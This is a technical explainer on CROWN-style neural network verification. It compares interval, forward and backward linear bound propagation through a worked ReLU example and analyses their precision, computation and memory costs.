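# Backward and forward bound propagation in CROWN-style neural network verifiers: precision against memory

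## How a verifier encloses a network between linear functions

A neural network verifier is a program that proves statements about a trained network for every input in some region. It does this by computing limits that the network's output cannot cross anywhere in the region. Testing cannot provide such a proof, because even the region around a single photograph contains more inputs than anyone could run, and correct predictions on some of them don't guarantee correct predictions on the rest.

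Verifiers in the CROWN family, named after a 2018 method, get those limits from linear functions. For each neuron, they find one linear function that is never above the neuron's value and another that is never below it. Linear functions are easy to minimise and maximise, so the verifier can compute numerical limits from them directly. It can build the functions backward from the output or forward from the input, and this choice affects how tight the limits are and how much time and memory they take to compute.

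### The robustness question

Suppose a classifier computes one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. Let x₀ be an input that it correctly classifies as class c. The classifier is robust at x₀ if class c keeps the highest score for every input x within distance ε of x₀. Robustness matters because of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so slightly that a person sees no difference, yet the prediction changes.

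Distance here means an ℓp norm. With p = ∞, each coordinate may change by up to ε independently of the others. With p = 2, the Euclidean distance is at most ε, and with p = 1, the absolute changes may add up to at most ε. In *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) frame verification as minimising the margin f_c(x) − f_y(x) over the ball, where f_c is the score of the correct class and f_y that of a rival. If the minimum is above zero for every rival, no input in the ball changes the prediction. The margin is a weighted sum of outputs, so a verifier can treat it as one more neuron at the end of the network.

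Finding the exact minimum is NP-hard, even for plain networks with ReLU activations. A ReLU outputs max(z, 0), so it keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Once we fix which side of zero each ReLU's input is on, the network is a single linear function and its minimum is easy to find. But n ReLUs that can switch give up to 2ⁿ combinations of sides, and there is probably no fast method that works for all networks, because a ReLU network can encode a Boolean formula. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that turns a formula with v variables and c clauses into a network with one hidden layer of c + 2v neurons. Some input produces a particular output if and only if the formula has a satisfying assignment. A fast exact verifier could therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, and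 3-SAT is NP-complete.

Approximation is also hard. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proved in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the ℓ1 distance to the nearest misclassified input within a factor of (1 − o(1)) ln n, where n is the number of neurons. They also note that Reluplex, an exact solver from 2017, could take a few hours to check one input of a network with 300 hidden neurons.

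The methods here compute a lower bound on the margin instead of its exact minimum. If the bound is positive, so is the true minimum, and the verifier has proved robustness. If the bound is zero or negative, the verifier returns "unknown", since the network may well be robust and the bound merely loose. Such a verifier is *sound*, because it never proves a false statement, but *incomplete*, because it fails to prove some true ones. LeCates and Wu (2026) point out in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* that their tool and its leading rivals compute in floating-point arithmetic, so the soundness guarantee holds only up to rounding. Many complete verifiers use branch and bound, which splits the problem into smaller cases and quickly bounds each one, so better bounds help them as well.

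The *certified radius* is the largest ε for which a verifier can prove that the prediction stays the same. A program finds it by bisection, trying a larger ε after a success and a smaller one after a failure. The certified radius never exceeds the true distance to the nearest misclassified input, and for a given network and input, a tighter verifier gives a larger one. Weng and colleagues compared their method with Reluplex on networks small enough for Reluplex to finish. The exact distance was two to three times their certified radius, but their method ran more than 10,000 times faster than Reluplex.

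### Intervals

The cheapest sound method is interval bound propagation, or IBP. It keeps two numbers per neuron, a lowest and a highest value, and pushes them through the network from input to output. Consider a neuron z = 2x₁ − x₂, with x₁ between 0 and 1 and x₂ between −1 and 3. The lowest z comes from the lowest x₁ and the highest x₂, because x₂ has a negative weight, and this gives −3. The highest z is 3 by the opposite choice. For a whole layer z = Wx + b the rule reads

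lowest z = W⁺ · (lowest x) + W⁻ · (highest x) + b,

where W⁺ keeps the positive weights and W⁻ the negative ones. The highest z follows by swapping "lowest" and "highest". A ReLU simply acts on both ends, so the range from −3 to 3 becomes 0 to 3.

IBP takes little more computation than running the network twice, but its intervals don't capture how neurons vary together. Suppose two neurons both equal x, and x lies between −1 and 1. Their difference is always zero, but IBP subtracts one interval from the other and gets a range from −2 to 2. These errors accumulate from layer to layer. Le, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding*, note that on deep networks the intervals often become vacuous.

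### Two lines around a ReLU

Linear functions fix the example above, because a verifier that stores both neurons as "x" computes their difference as exactly zero. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) observes that linear bound propagation adds no error when it composes linear functions. All the loss of precision comes from the nonlinear steps, where the verifier needs a *relaxation*, meaning one linear function below the operation and one above it, valid on a known range.

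Let z be the input of a ReLU, with l ≤ z ≤ u. If l is at least zero, the ReLU passes z through unchanged. If u is at most zero, it outputs zero. In both cases the neuron is *stable* and a single line describes it exactly. The remaining case, l < 0 < u, is the *unstable* neuron, whose graph has a kink inside the range. The best upper line joins the two end points of the graph, (l, 0) and (u, u):

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

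Any line αz with slope α between 0 and 1 can serve as the lower bound on the ReLU, because αz is at most z when z is positive and at most zero when z is negative.

With l = −1 and u = 3, the upper line is 0.75(z + 1). IBP would allow any point in a box of width 4 and height 3, which has an area of 12. The upper line and the flat lower line (α = 0) enclose an area of 6. A lower line parallel to the upper one (α = 0.75) reduces the area to 3, and α = 1 reduces it to 2. If the range ran from −3 to 1 instead, the flat line would give the smallest area of the three.

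Early methods differ largely in how they choose this slope. Fast-Lin, by Weng and colleagues, always uses the parallel line. CROWN, introduced a few months later by Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, lets the two slopes differ and chooses them neuron by neuron. Zhang and colleagues attribute certified radii up to 26% larger than Fast-Lin's mainly to this freedom. DeepPoly, a closely related method, picks whichever of α = 0 and α = 1 leaves the smaller area. This is only a rule of thumb, because a lower line with a larger area can give a better bound at the output. A later method, α-CROWN, therefore treats each α as an adjustable parameter and tunes it by gradient descent on the output bound itself. LeCates and Wu also keep separate slopes for the output's lower and upper bounds, because the best values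 usually differ.

### From a linear function to a number

Once a verifier has a linear function of the input, it must turn it into a number. This step is *concretization*. For a linear function a·x + c on the ball of radius ε around x₀, Hölder's inequality gives the answer in closed form:

minimum = a·x₀ + c − ε‖a‖_q, maximum = a·x₀ + c + ε‖a‖_q, with 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The norm ‖a‖_q is the *dual norm* of the norm that measures the perturbation. For p = ∞ it is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients in a, for p = 2 it is the Euclidean length of a, and for p = 1 it is the largest absolute value among the coefficients.

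Take 3x₁ − 4x₂ + 1 around x₀ = (2, 1), with ε = 0.1. At the centre the function equals 3.

| Perturbation norm | Dual norm of (3, −4) | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 3 + 4 = 7 | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| ℓ2 | √(9 + 16) = 5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| ℓ1 | 4 | 2.6 | 3.4 |

In the ℓ∞ case, the minimum is at the corner (1.9, 1.1), where both coordinates have moved as far as they can in the direction that lowers the function. In the ℓ1 case, the whole perturbation budget goes to x₂ because it has the larger coefficient.

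If this function were a lower bound on a classifier's margin, its minimum of 2.3 would prove robustness at ε = 0.1 in the ℓ∞ norm. Dividing 3 by 7 would give a certified radius of about 0.43, but this calculation is valid only if the network is linear. In any other network, a larger ε widens the ranges of the hidden neurons, which changes the relaxations and gives the verifier a different linear function. The certified radius is therefore found by bisection on ε, with the bounds recomputed at each step.

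### Why hidden layers come first

The two lines around a ReLU depend on l and u, which the verifier has to compute for each hidden neuron. If the computed range is too narrow, the bound is false, because the upper line falls below the ReLU outside that range. For the range from −1 to 3, the upper line gives 3.75 at z = 4, where the ReLU outputs 4. A range that is too wide keeps the bound valid but loosens it. Doubling the range to −2 and 6 doubles the gap between the upper line and the ReLU at z = 0, from 0.75 to 1.5. The extra width can also make the verifier treat a stable neuron as unstable.

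These hidden ranges are called *intermediate bounds*, and the verifier must compute them layer by layer. The first hidden layer is a linear function of the input, so its ranges are exact. They determine the relaxations for the first layer of ReLUs, which the verifier then uses to bound the second layer, and so on up to the output. Loose bounds in an early layer therefore loosen the bounds in every later one. Likewise, *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) notes that DeepPoly's precision on a nonlinear operation depends on how tight the intervals of the incoming neurons are.

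Bounding the hidden neurons also takes most of the computation, since they usually outnumber outputs by orders of magnitude. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025) report in *Clip-and-Verify* that, for a network with hidden layers of 4096, 2048 and 100 neurons, recomputing all intermediate bounds could take 10 seconds for each subproblem of a branch-and-bound search, while concretizing stored linear functions again over a smaller input region took 0.3 seconds. They also report that existing tools generally compute the intermediate bounds once at the start and don't update them during the search.

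A verifier can bound a deep neuron by linear functions of the input in two ways. *Backsubstitution* starts from the neuron and repeatedly replaces each layer's variables with linear bounds in the previous layer's variables, until only the input variables remain. *Forward linear propagation* starts from the input, stores two linear functions of the input for every neuron, and computes each layer's functions from those of the previous layer. One forward pass covers the whole network, but every stored function needs a coefficient for each input coordinate that may vary. Backsubstitution must start again for each layer whose ranges the verifier needs. Shi and colleagues, who combine the two methods, describe backsubstitution as slower but tighter than forward propagation.

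Tools also combine these methods with plain intervals. LeCates and Wu's program Luna first runs interval bound propagation (IBP) to find the neurons that are already stable, then runs backward passes only for the unstable ones. CROWN-IBP keeps the interval ranges for all hidden layers and runs a single backward pass from the output, which is faster but less precise.

### Self-attention

Two lines are enough to enclose a ReLU because it has one input, but they are not enough for *self-attention*, a step in the transformer, the architecture behind current language models. Self-attention lets every position in a sequence draw on every other position. For text, each position holds a word as a vector of numbers called its embedding.

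Three learned linear maps turn the vector at each position into a *query*, a *key* and a *value*. To update position i, the network computes a score for every position by taking the dot product of i's query with that position's key, which means multiplying the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adding the results. *Softmax* then exponentiates each score and divides it by the total, giving positive weights that sum to one. For instance, scores of 0 and 1.1 become weights of about 0.25 and 0.75. The output at position i is the weighted average of all the values.

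The linear maps pose no problem, since they multiply a varying quantity by a fixed, learned number. But the dot product multiplies the query by the key, and both can vary when the input words vary. The final average also multiplies varying weights by varying values, and softmax adds a division by a varying total. A product xy is not linear in x and y together, so the verifier has to enclose it between two planes over a rectangle of possible values. Each output also depends on all positions at once, so a backward pass that begins at one word must track the whole sentence after a single attention layer.

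### Where the methods come from

Fast-Lin appeared in April 2018 and handled only ReLU networks. CROWN followed later that year from some of the same researchers and extended the idea to other activation functions, such as tanh and sigmoid. It could certify a network of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. DeepPoly, by Gagandeep Singh and colleagues, came out at a programming-languages conference in 2019. It draws on abstract interpretation, a technique for analysing software by following sets of possible values through a program. *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (2025) explains that DeepPoly stores two numbers and two linear expressions for each neuron, and that backsubstitution carries the expressions back to the input. This is the same method as CROWN, described in different terms, and LeCates and Wu treat the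 two analyses as equivalent.

The best-known implementation today is auto_LiRPA, a Python library that applies linear bound propagation to general network architectures, including transformers. The verifier α,β-CROWN is built on it and adds slope optimisation and branch and bound. According to Zhou and colleagues, whose own method is part of α,β-CROWN, the tool won the annual verification competition VNN-COMP every year from 2021 to 2025. It won again narrowly in July 2026. Ladner and colleagues report that it scored 2344.0 points in the regular track, followed by Vibecheck with 2278.6, PyRAT with 1813.6 and NeuralSAT, which also relies on auto_LiRPA, with 1725.5. Vibecheck is a newcomer that its developers built in two months with an AI coding assistant, and it also uses bound propagation with optimised ReLU slopes.

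Luna, a newer and narrower tool, implements IBP, CROWN and α-CROWN in C++ so that verifiers outside Python can use them. Its list of supported operations does not include softmax. In its developers' tests against auto_LiRPA on 11 benchmarks, run on CPUs, Luna's average bounds were tighter on five, equal on four and very slightly looser on two. On GPUs, Luna was generally two to three times as fast as auto_LiRPA.

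The 2026 competition also gives a rough idea of how much bound propagation can prove without branching. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal baseline, only searched for counterexamples and then tried CROWN and α-CROWN through auto_LiRPA. It proved 544 properties, against 1,982 for α,β-CROWN, but it was at a disadvantage because it ran on a machine without a graphics processor. Fourteen of its answers were counted as incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample.

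## One small network bounded by intervals, forward and backward

Forward and backward propagation can use exactly the same lines around every ReLU and still give different bounds. A worked example by Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, the paper that introduced auto_LiRPA, is small enough to show why. The network has two inputs, two hidden layers of two ReLUs each, one output and no biases:

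z₁ = 2x₁ + x₂, z₂ = −3x₁ + 4x₂

h₁ = ReLU(z₁), h₂ = ReLU(z₂)

s₁ = 4h₁ − 2h₂, s₂ = 2h₁ + h₂

t₁ = ReLU(s₁), t₂ = ReLU(s₂)

y = −2t₁ + t₂

The input region is the ℓ∞ ball of radius 2 around (0, 1), so x₁ runs from −2 to 2 and x₂ from −1 to 3.

### The exact range

This network is simple enough to solve by hand. Since h₁ and h₂ are never negative, neither is s₂, so t₂ = s₂. The output is then y = 2h₁ + h₂ when s₁ is at most zero, and y = −6h₁ + 5h₂ when s₁ is positive. Each formula is linear once we fix the signs of z₁ and z₂, so y reaches its extremes at corners of the linear pieces.

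The minimum of y is −33, at x = (2, 1.5), where h₁ = 5.5 and h₂ = 0. The maximum is 132/7, or about 18.86, at x = (6/7, 3), where s₁ = 0. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) uses the same network and reports −33.0 and 18.89 from a mixed-integer solver, though the second figure is slightly too high.

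### Intervals

Interval propagation gives −5 to 7 for z₁ and −10 to 18 for z₂, and both ranges are exact. After the ReLUs, h₁ lies between 0 and 7 and h₂ between 0 and 18. The second layer follows:

s₁: from 4·0 − 2·18 = −36 to 4·7 − 2·0 = 28

s₂: from 0 to 2·7 + 18 = 32

The output then lies between −2·28 + 0 = −56 and −2·0 + 32 = 32.

No input gives s₂ = 32, because that would require both z₁ = 7, which occurs only when x₁ = 2, and z₂ = 18, which occurs only when x₁ = −2.

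### Forward

Forward linear propagation avoids this particular mistake by storing a lower and an upper linear function of x for every neuron. For an affine layer s = Wh + b, the rule looks like the interval rule, with functions in place of numbers:

lower(s) = W⁺ · lower(h) + W⁻ · upper(h) + b

upper(s) = W⁺ · upper(h) + W⁻ · lower(h) + b

For an unstable ReLU h = ReLU(z) with z between l and u, the rule is

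lower(h) = α · lower(z), upper(h) = u(upper(z) − l)/(u − l).

A stable ReLU either leaves the lower and upper functions unchanged or sets both to zero. Xu and colleagues fix α = 0 in this example, so the lower function of every unstable ReLU is zero.

The first layer is exact. With the ranges above, its ReLUs get these upper functions:

upper(h₁) = (7/12)(z₁ + 5) = 1.167x₁ + 0.583x₂ + 2.917

upper(h₂) = (9/14)(z₂ + 10) = −1.929x₁ + 2.571x₂ + 6.429

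In the second layer, a positive weight takes the function on the same side and a negative weight takes the one on the opposite side:

lower(s₁) = −2 · upper(h₂) = 3.857x₁ − 5.143x₂ − 12.857, with minimum −36

upper(s₁) = 4 · upper(h₁) = 4.667x₁ + 2.333x₂ + 11.667, with maximum 28

lower(s₂) = 0

upper(s₂) = 2 · upper(h₁) + upper(h₂) = 0.405x₁ + 3.738x₂ + 12.262, with maximum 24.29

The range of s₁ is unchanged, but the upper bound of s₂ has dropped from 32 to 24.29. The two coefficients of x₁, +2.333 and −1.929, nearly cancel when they are added in one function.

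The ReLU after s₂ is stable. The one after s₁ is not, and its upper line is 0.4375s₁ + 15.75. The output functions are therefore

lower(y) = −2 · (0.4375 · upper(s₁) + 15.75) + lower(s₂) = −4.083x₁ − 2.042x₂ − 41.708

upper(y) = −2 · 0 + upper(s₂).

Their minimum and maximum are −56 and 24.29. Forward propagation has improved the upper bound, but its lower bound is no better than the interval one.

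### Backward

Backsubstitution keeps a single expression for the output and rewrites it layer by layer. Suppose it has reached y ≥ c·h + d, where c holds one coefficient per neuron. At an unstable ReLU, the rule depends on the sign of that neuron's coefficient cᵢ:

- If cᵢ is positive or zero, replace hᵢ by its lower line αzᵢ.
- If cᵢ is negative, replace hᵢ by its upper line u(zᵢ − l)/(u − l).

An affine layer z = Wh′ + b requires no choice between lines. The coefficients c become cW, and the constant d becomes d + c·b. For an upper bound on y, the choice between the two lines is reversed.

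The forward rule thus chooses between lower and upper functions separately for each weight at the affine layer, whereas the backward rule chooses at the ReLU, after matrix multiplication has added up everything that reaches the neuron.

For the lower bound, t₁ has coefficient −2 and takes its upper line, while t₂ equals s₂:

y ≥ −2(0.4375s₁ + 15.75) + s₂ = −0.875s₁ + s₂ − 31.5

Now insert the definitions of s₁ and s₂:

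−0.875(4h₁ − 2h₂) + (2h₁ + h₂) − 31.5 = (−3.5 + 2)h₁ + (1.75 + 1)h₂ − 31.5 = −1.5h₁ + 2.75h₂ − 31.5

The coefficient of h₁ is negative, so h₁ takes its upper line. The coefficient of h₂ is positive, so h₂ takes its lower line, which is zero:

y ≥ −1.5 · (7/12)(z₁ + 5) − 31.5 = −0.875z₁ − 35.875 = −1.75x₁ − 0.875x₂ − 35.875

The minimum is at x = (2, 3) and equals −42. The upper bound starts from y ≤ −2·0 + s₂ and leads to the same function as the forward pass, with maximum 170/7, about 24.29. (Xu and colleagues print 24.29 for one pass and 24.28 for the other, which is only rounding.)

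| Neuron | Intervals | Forward | Backward | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ | −36 to 28 | −36 to 28 | −36 to 28 | −36 to 22 |
| s₂ | 0 to 32 | 0 to 24.29 | 0 to 24.29 | 0 to 20 |
| y | −56 to 32 | −56 to 24.29 | −42 to 24.29 | −33 to 18.86 |

Xu and colleagues reuse the forward ranges of s₁ and s₂ for the backward pass on y. Separate backward passes for s₁ and s₂ would have given the same ranges, because only one layer of ReLUs lies between them and the input, so h₁ and h₂ each reach s₁ by a single path. Forward and backward propagation can differ only where paths split and meet again. The time and memory required for the extra precision depend on how many neurons need their own backward pass.

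### Where the 14 points come from

The hidden activation h₁ reaches the output by two paths. Through s₁ it has coefficient −3.5, and through s₂ it has +2. The backward pass adds them to −1.5 and then uses the upper line of h₁ once. The forward pass has already relaxed each path on its own, and its lower bound contains

−3.5 · upper(h₁) + 2 · lower(h₁).

At x = (2, 3), the upper function of h₁ is 7 and the lower function is 0. The forward bound therefore uses 7 for h₁ on the first path and 0 on the second, although both paths go through the same neuron. As a result, the positive path adds 0 instead of 2·7 = 14.

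In a layered network, matrix multiplication adds up the coefficients automatically. For networks with branches, such as skip connections, Xu and colleagues' algorithm counts how many later nodes have yet to send coefficients back to each node. It relaxes a node only when that node's count reaches zero and all its coefficients have been added together. *Improving the Tightness of Convex Relaxation Bounds for Training Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (2020) gives the same reason for computing bounds in a backward pass: the best choice at a ReLU depends on the product of all the linear operations after it.

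### Why backward is never looser

The example generalises. Suppose both methods use the same two lines for every ReLU, and a hidden activation h has forward bounds L(x) ≤ h ≤ U(x) on the input region. Let P be the sum of the positive coefficients h receives along its different paths, and N the sum of the absolute values of the negative ones.

For a lower bound on the output, the forward method pairs every positive coefficient with L and every negative one with U. Its contribution from h is

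P·L − N·U.

The backward method adds the coefficients first. Its contribution is (P − N)·L if P is at least N, and (P − N)·U otherwise. Subtracting it from the forward contribution gives, in both cases,

forward − backward = min(P, N) · (L − U).

The factor min(P, N) is never negative, and L − U is never positive on the input region because h lies between L and U there. So the forward contribution is never larger than the backward one.

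The argument extends to the whole network by converting the forward bound into the backward bound one layer at a time, starting at the output. The lines around a ReLU have nonnegative slopes, so they never change the sign of a coefficient. Each conversion only changes the order in one layer from "choose, then add" to "add, then choose", and leaves the constants unchanged. By the formula above, no conversion can lower the bound at any input. At the input layer, both functions of xᵢ are xᵢ itself, so L − U is zero and the order makes no difference. The backward function therefore lies on or above the forward function throughout the region, and its minimum is at least as high. Upper bounds follow by symmetry.

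For h₁ in the example, P = 2 and N = 3.5, so the forward function lies below the backward one by 2 · upper(h₁), which is 14 at x = (2, 3), where both functions have their minimum. For h₂ both coefficients are positive, so N = 0 and forward propagation loses no precision. It also loses no precision on the upper bound, where the flat lower line of t₁ removes the path through s₁.

Shi and colleagues explain the advantage less strictly, by tracking the gap between the coefficients of the upper and lower functions. In forward propagation, each layer multiplies this gap by the absolute values of its weights, so the gap grows quickly. Backward propagation keeps the signs of the weights, so terms can cancel. They conclude only that backward bounds "tend to be tighter". The argument above gives a stronger result, but it requires both methods to use the same relaxations. Not every forward method loses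 the cancellation. Zonotopes keep it because their neurons share noise symbols.

### What the backward pass still misses

The bound of −42 is still 9 below the true minimum, and combining the same lines differently would not tighten it. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) treats Fast-Lin, CROWN and DeepPoly as greedy ways of solving a relaxed minimisation problem. According to *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020), the backward pass finds the optimal value of that problem when each neuron has a fixed pair of bounding functions.

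At x = (2, 3), the values h₁ = 7, h₂ = 0, s₁ = 28, s₂ = 14, t₁ = 28 and t₂ = 14 satisfy every line and every affine equation, and they give y = −42. The real network has h₂ = 6 and outputs −12 at this input, but the flat lower line allows h₂ to be zero.

Relaxing neurons one by one also has a cost of its own, which Zelazny, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimizing Back-Substitution Methods for Neural Network Verification*, illustrate with the sum

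ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with both inputs between −1 and 1.

Intervals give an upper bound of 4. Backsubstitution replaces each ReLU by half of its input plus 1, so x₂ cancels and the bound becomes x₁ + 2, which is at most 3. The true maximum is 2. Each upper line touches its ReLU only where the ReLU's input is −2 or 2, and the two ReLU inputs can't both take these values at once, so the sum of the lines stays at least 1 above the function. Zelazny and colleagues' method, DeepMIP, uses a mixed-integer solver to find such gaps during backsubstitution and then shifts the bound by the gap. Here, shifting the bound of 3 down by 1 makes it exact. On Xu and colleagues' network, the smallest gap between the output and its backward lower function is 7.69, so the same correction would raise the lower bound from −42 to −34.31. However, finding the gap requires solving another optimisation problem.

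Better intermediate bounds help about as much. The true maximum of s₁ is 22, not 28. With 22 as the upper bound, the upper line of t₁ would be lower and the same backward pass would give −34.55. Marzari and colleagues pursue this idea by estimating hidden ranges from random inputs. Sampling can miss the extremes, so their bounds hold only with a stated confidence and are not proofs in the usual sense.

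### When the slopes depend on the ranges

The proof compares two methods with fixed, identical relaxations, but actual verifiers often choose relaxations based on the intermediate bounds. For ReLUs, CROWN usually uses the same area rule as DeepPoly, which sets the slope to 1 if u is at least |l| and to 0 otherwise. A change in l or u can therefore change the slope.

The rule gives loose bounds on this network. It sets the slope of the lower lines for h₁ and h₂ to 1, so they reach −5 and −10, although a ReLU is never negative. The computed range of s₁ widens to [−40, 38.67], and the lower bound on s₂ becomes −8. The next table gives the resulting lower bounds on y, whose true minimum is −33.

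| Lower slopes | Ranges of s₁ and s₂ from | Forward | Backward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | Linear functions | −56 | −42 |
| CROWN's rule | Linear functions | −81.33 | −78 |
| CROWN's rule | Intervals | −69.33 | −66 |

Within each row, backward propagation gives a better bound than forward propagation, as proved, but this isn't guaranteed between rows. Forward propagation with flat lines beats backward propagation with CROWN's rule, and so do plain intervals, which give −56. With CROWN's rule, interval ranges for the second layer, which take less computation, even lead to a better result than ranges from linear functions. One small network doesn't show that the rule is bad in general. With slope 0, the lines always stay inside the interval box, so linear bounds can't be worse than intervals.

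The lower bound can jump even with a single neuron. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, consider y = ReLU(x + w) + 1 for x between −1 and 1. When w is zero or slightly negative, the area rule gives slope 0 and the lower bound is 1, which is exact. When w is slightly positive, the rule gives slope 1 and the lower bound falls to w, close to zero, while the true minimum is still 1.

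Tightening a range can trigger the same switch. Suppose the input of a ReLU lies between −1 and 1.05. A loose method that computes a range of −1.1 to 1.05 gets slope 0 and a lower bound of 0 on the ReLU's output, while a tighter method that computes the exact range gets slope 1 and a lower bound of −1. So if backward passes give tighter intermediate bounds than forward ones, and this changes the slopes, the final backward bound can be looser. Balauca and colleagues note for similar reasons that CROWN-IBP, which takes its hidden ranges from intervals, is not strictly more or less precise than either IBP or DeepPoly.

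α-CROWN doesn't depend on a fixed rule, because it tunes the slopes. According to LeCates and Wu, it starts from CROWN's choices and runs one last backward pass after a fixed number of steps. Starting from the ranges in the flat-line example, the best slope for h₂ in the final pass is about 0.08, and it raises the lower bound from −42 to −40.69. Tuning the slopes behind the range of s₁ as well lowers its upper end from 28 to 24.5 and raises the bound on y to −36.75.

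## Full backsubstitution on deep networks: CROWN, DeepPoly and GPUPoly

On the small network, backsubstitution raised the lower bound on y from −56 to −42 with a few extra multiplications. It takes much more computation on a deep network, where CROWN and DeepPoly, in their full form, run a separate backward pass for each hidden layer to find the ranges of its neurons.

### Counting the matrix products

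In a network with L fully connected layers, N neurons per layer and N inputs, a verifier can treat all neurons of a layer together. For layer ℓ, it starts from that layer's weight matrix, whose rows express the N neurons in terms of the previous layer. It replaces each ReLU with one of its two lines, which scales the coefficients by the lines' slopes, and multiplies the result by the weight matrix of layer ℓ − 1. It repeats these two steps layer by layer until it reaches the input.

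Layer 1 needs no product, layer 2 needs one, layer 3 needs two, and so on. The total is

0 + 1 + 2 + … + (L − 1) = L(L − 1)/2.

Each product of two N × N matrices takes N³ multiplications, so the lower bounds take L(L − 1)/2 · N³ in all, and the upper bounds take the same number. The ReLU steps add only N² each. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (Müller, Serre and colleagues, 2020) gives the same order, L²N³, for backsubstitution and calls it DeepPoly's main bottleneck. Interval propagation needs only one matrix-vector product per layer for each side, or LN² multiplications per side. For ten layers of 1,000 neurons, the lower bounds take 10 million multiplications with intervals and 45 billion with backsubstitution.

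Doubling the depth roughly quadruples the work because it increases the number of products, while doubling the width multiplies the work by eight because each product is larger. With intervals, doubling the depth only doubles the work, and doubling the width quadruples it.

Depth has little effect on the size of the coefficient matrices. After multiplying by a layer's weights, the verifier can discard the old matrix and keep only the new one. It still uses the weights of the earlier layers and the lower and upper linear bounds on each of their ReLUs. Adding layers to a fully connected network therefore mainly increases the running time, while widening the layers also makes the matrices larger.

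### One run of the network as the unit

For other architectures, computation is easier to measure in inference passes, each being one run of the network on one input. Propagating a single linear expression from one neuron back to the input uses each weight along the way about once, so it takes roughly as much computation as one inference pass. Forward linear propagation carries one coefficient per perturbed input coordinate through the network, so it takes about one inference pass per perturbed coordinate.

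Let K be the number of outputs, D the perturbed input dimension and M the number of neurons that need bounds. The table also gives the counts for a classifier with 10 classes, 3,072 inputs and 967,000 neurons.

| Method | Inference passes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals only | About 2 | 2 |
| Intervals for hidden layers, one backward pass from the output | About K | 10 |
| Forward only | About D | 3,072 |
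| Forward for hidden layers, one backward pass from the output | About D + K | 3,082 |
| Backward for every layer | Up to M | 967,000 |

The library auto_LiRPA offers all of these. The second and fourth methods save most of the work by accepting looser hidden ranges.

Going by these counts, forward propagation is cheaper than full backsubstitution when D is smaller than M. An exact count for the fully connected network, now with D inputs, favours it even more. The linear functions of the first layer are simply its weights, so forward propagation needs L − 1 products, each of an N × N matrix with an N × D matrix:

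forward = (L − 1) · N²D.

Every backward pass that starts after the first layer ends with a product of that same size, because it has to go through the first layer's weights. Before that, it goes through the hidden layers in between:

backward = (L − 1) · N²D + (L − 1)(L − 2)/2 · N³.

So with equal widths, forward propagation never takes more multiplications than backsubstitution. The ratio of backward to forward multiplications is 1 + (L − 2)N/(2D). For six hidden layers of 500 neurons, backsubstitution takes a third more multiplications with the 3,072 inputs of a small colour image, and 2.3 times as many with the 784 inputs of a handwritten digit. The ratio grows with depth and width and shrinks with the number of inputs.

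Backsubstitution can take less computation than forward propagation for two reasons. If the first hidden layer is much narrower than the later ones, a backward pass needs little computation there, while forward propagation carries all D coefficients through the wide layers. More often, backsubstitution takes less computation because it can skip neurons. A verifier only has to start backward passes for neurons whose sign is still undetermined, whereas forward propagation needs the functions of nearly all neurons to build those of the next layer. On a network with 230,000 neurons and 3,072 perturbed inputs, backsubstitution takes less computation once fewer than about 1.3% of the neurons need a pass.

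### The size of the coefficient matrix

A layer with 64 channels on a 32 × 32 image has 65,536 neurons. To express such a layer in terms of another of the same size, a verifier needs 65,536² coefficients, or about 4.3 billion. Stored as 32-bit numbers, the coefficients for the lower bounds alone take up 17.2 GB, more than the 16 GB on the GPU that Müller and colleagues used. The upper bounds need a second matrix, and during each product the old and new matrices are both in memory.

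For the same layer, forward propagation stores 65,536 × 3,072 coefficients per side, which take 0.8 GB. If only a 5 × 5 patch of the image may change, only 75 input coordinates vary and the coefficients take 20 MB. In the hidden layers, the matrix of a backward pass stays the same size however few inputs vary.

These figures assume that every neuron depends on every neuron of the layer before. In a convolutional layer, each neuron reads only a small window of the previous layer, and all positions use the same weights, called the filter. Going one layer further back widens the window from w to

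(w − 1) · s + f,

where f is the width of the filter and s the stride, the distance between neighbouring windows. With 3 × 3 filters, a stride of 1 and 64 channels throughout, the matrix for 65,536 neurons grows as follows (ignoring the windows that the image edge cuts off):

| Layers back | Window | Coefficients per neuron | One side of the bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 3 | 576 | 0.15 GB |
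| 5 | 11 × 11 | 7,744 | 2.0 GB |
| 10 | 21 × 21 | 28,224 | 7.4 GB |
| 15 | 31 × 31 | 61,504 | 16.1 GB |

Depth therefore affects memory use in convolutional networks, because the saving is very large at the start of a backward pass and almost gone after 15 layers.

The first matrix is smaller still because it contains only copies of the filter, whose 3 · 3 · 64 · 64 = 36,864 weights take up 147 KB. The next ReLU step ends this sharing, because each neuron has its own range and therefore its own slope. From then on the verifier needs separate coefficients for each of the 1,024 positions, which accounts for the 0.15 GB. *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* introduced a storage format for these patterns. It divides a large coefficient matrix into blocks and stores each in the most compact form that fits, such as a shared filter, a diagonal of ReLU slopes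 or a set of windows.

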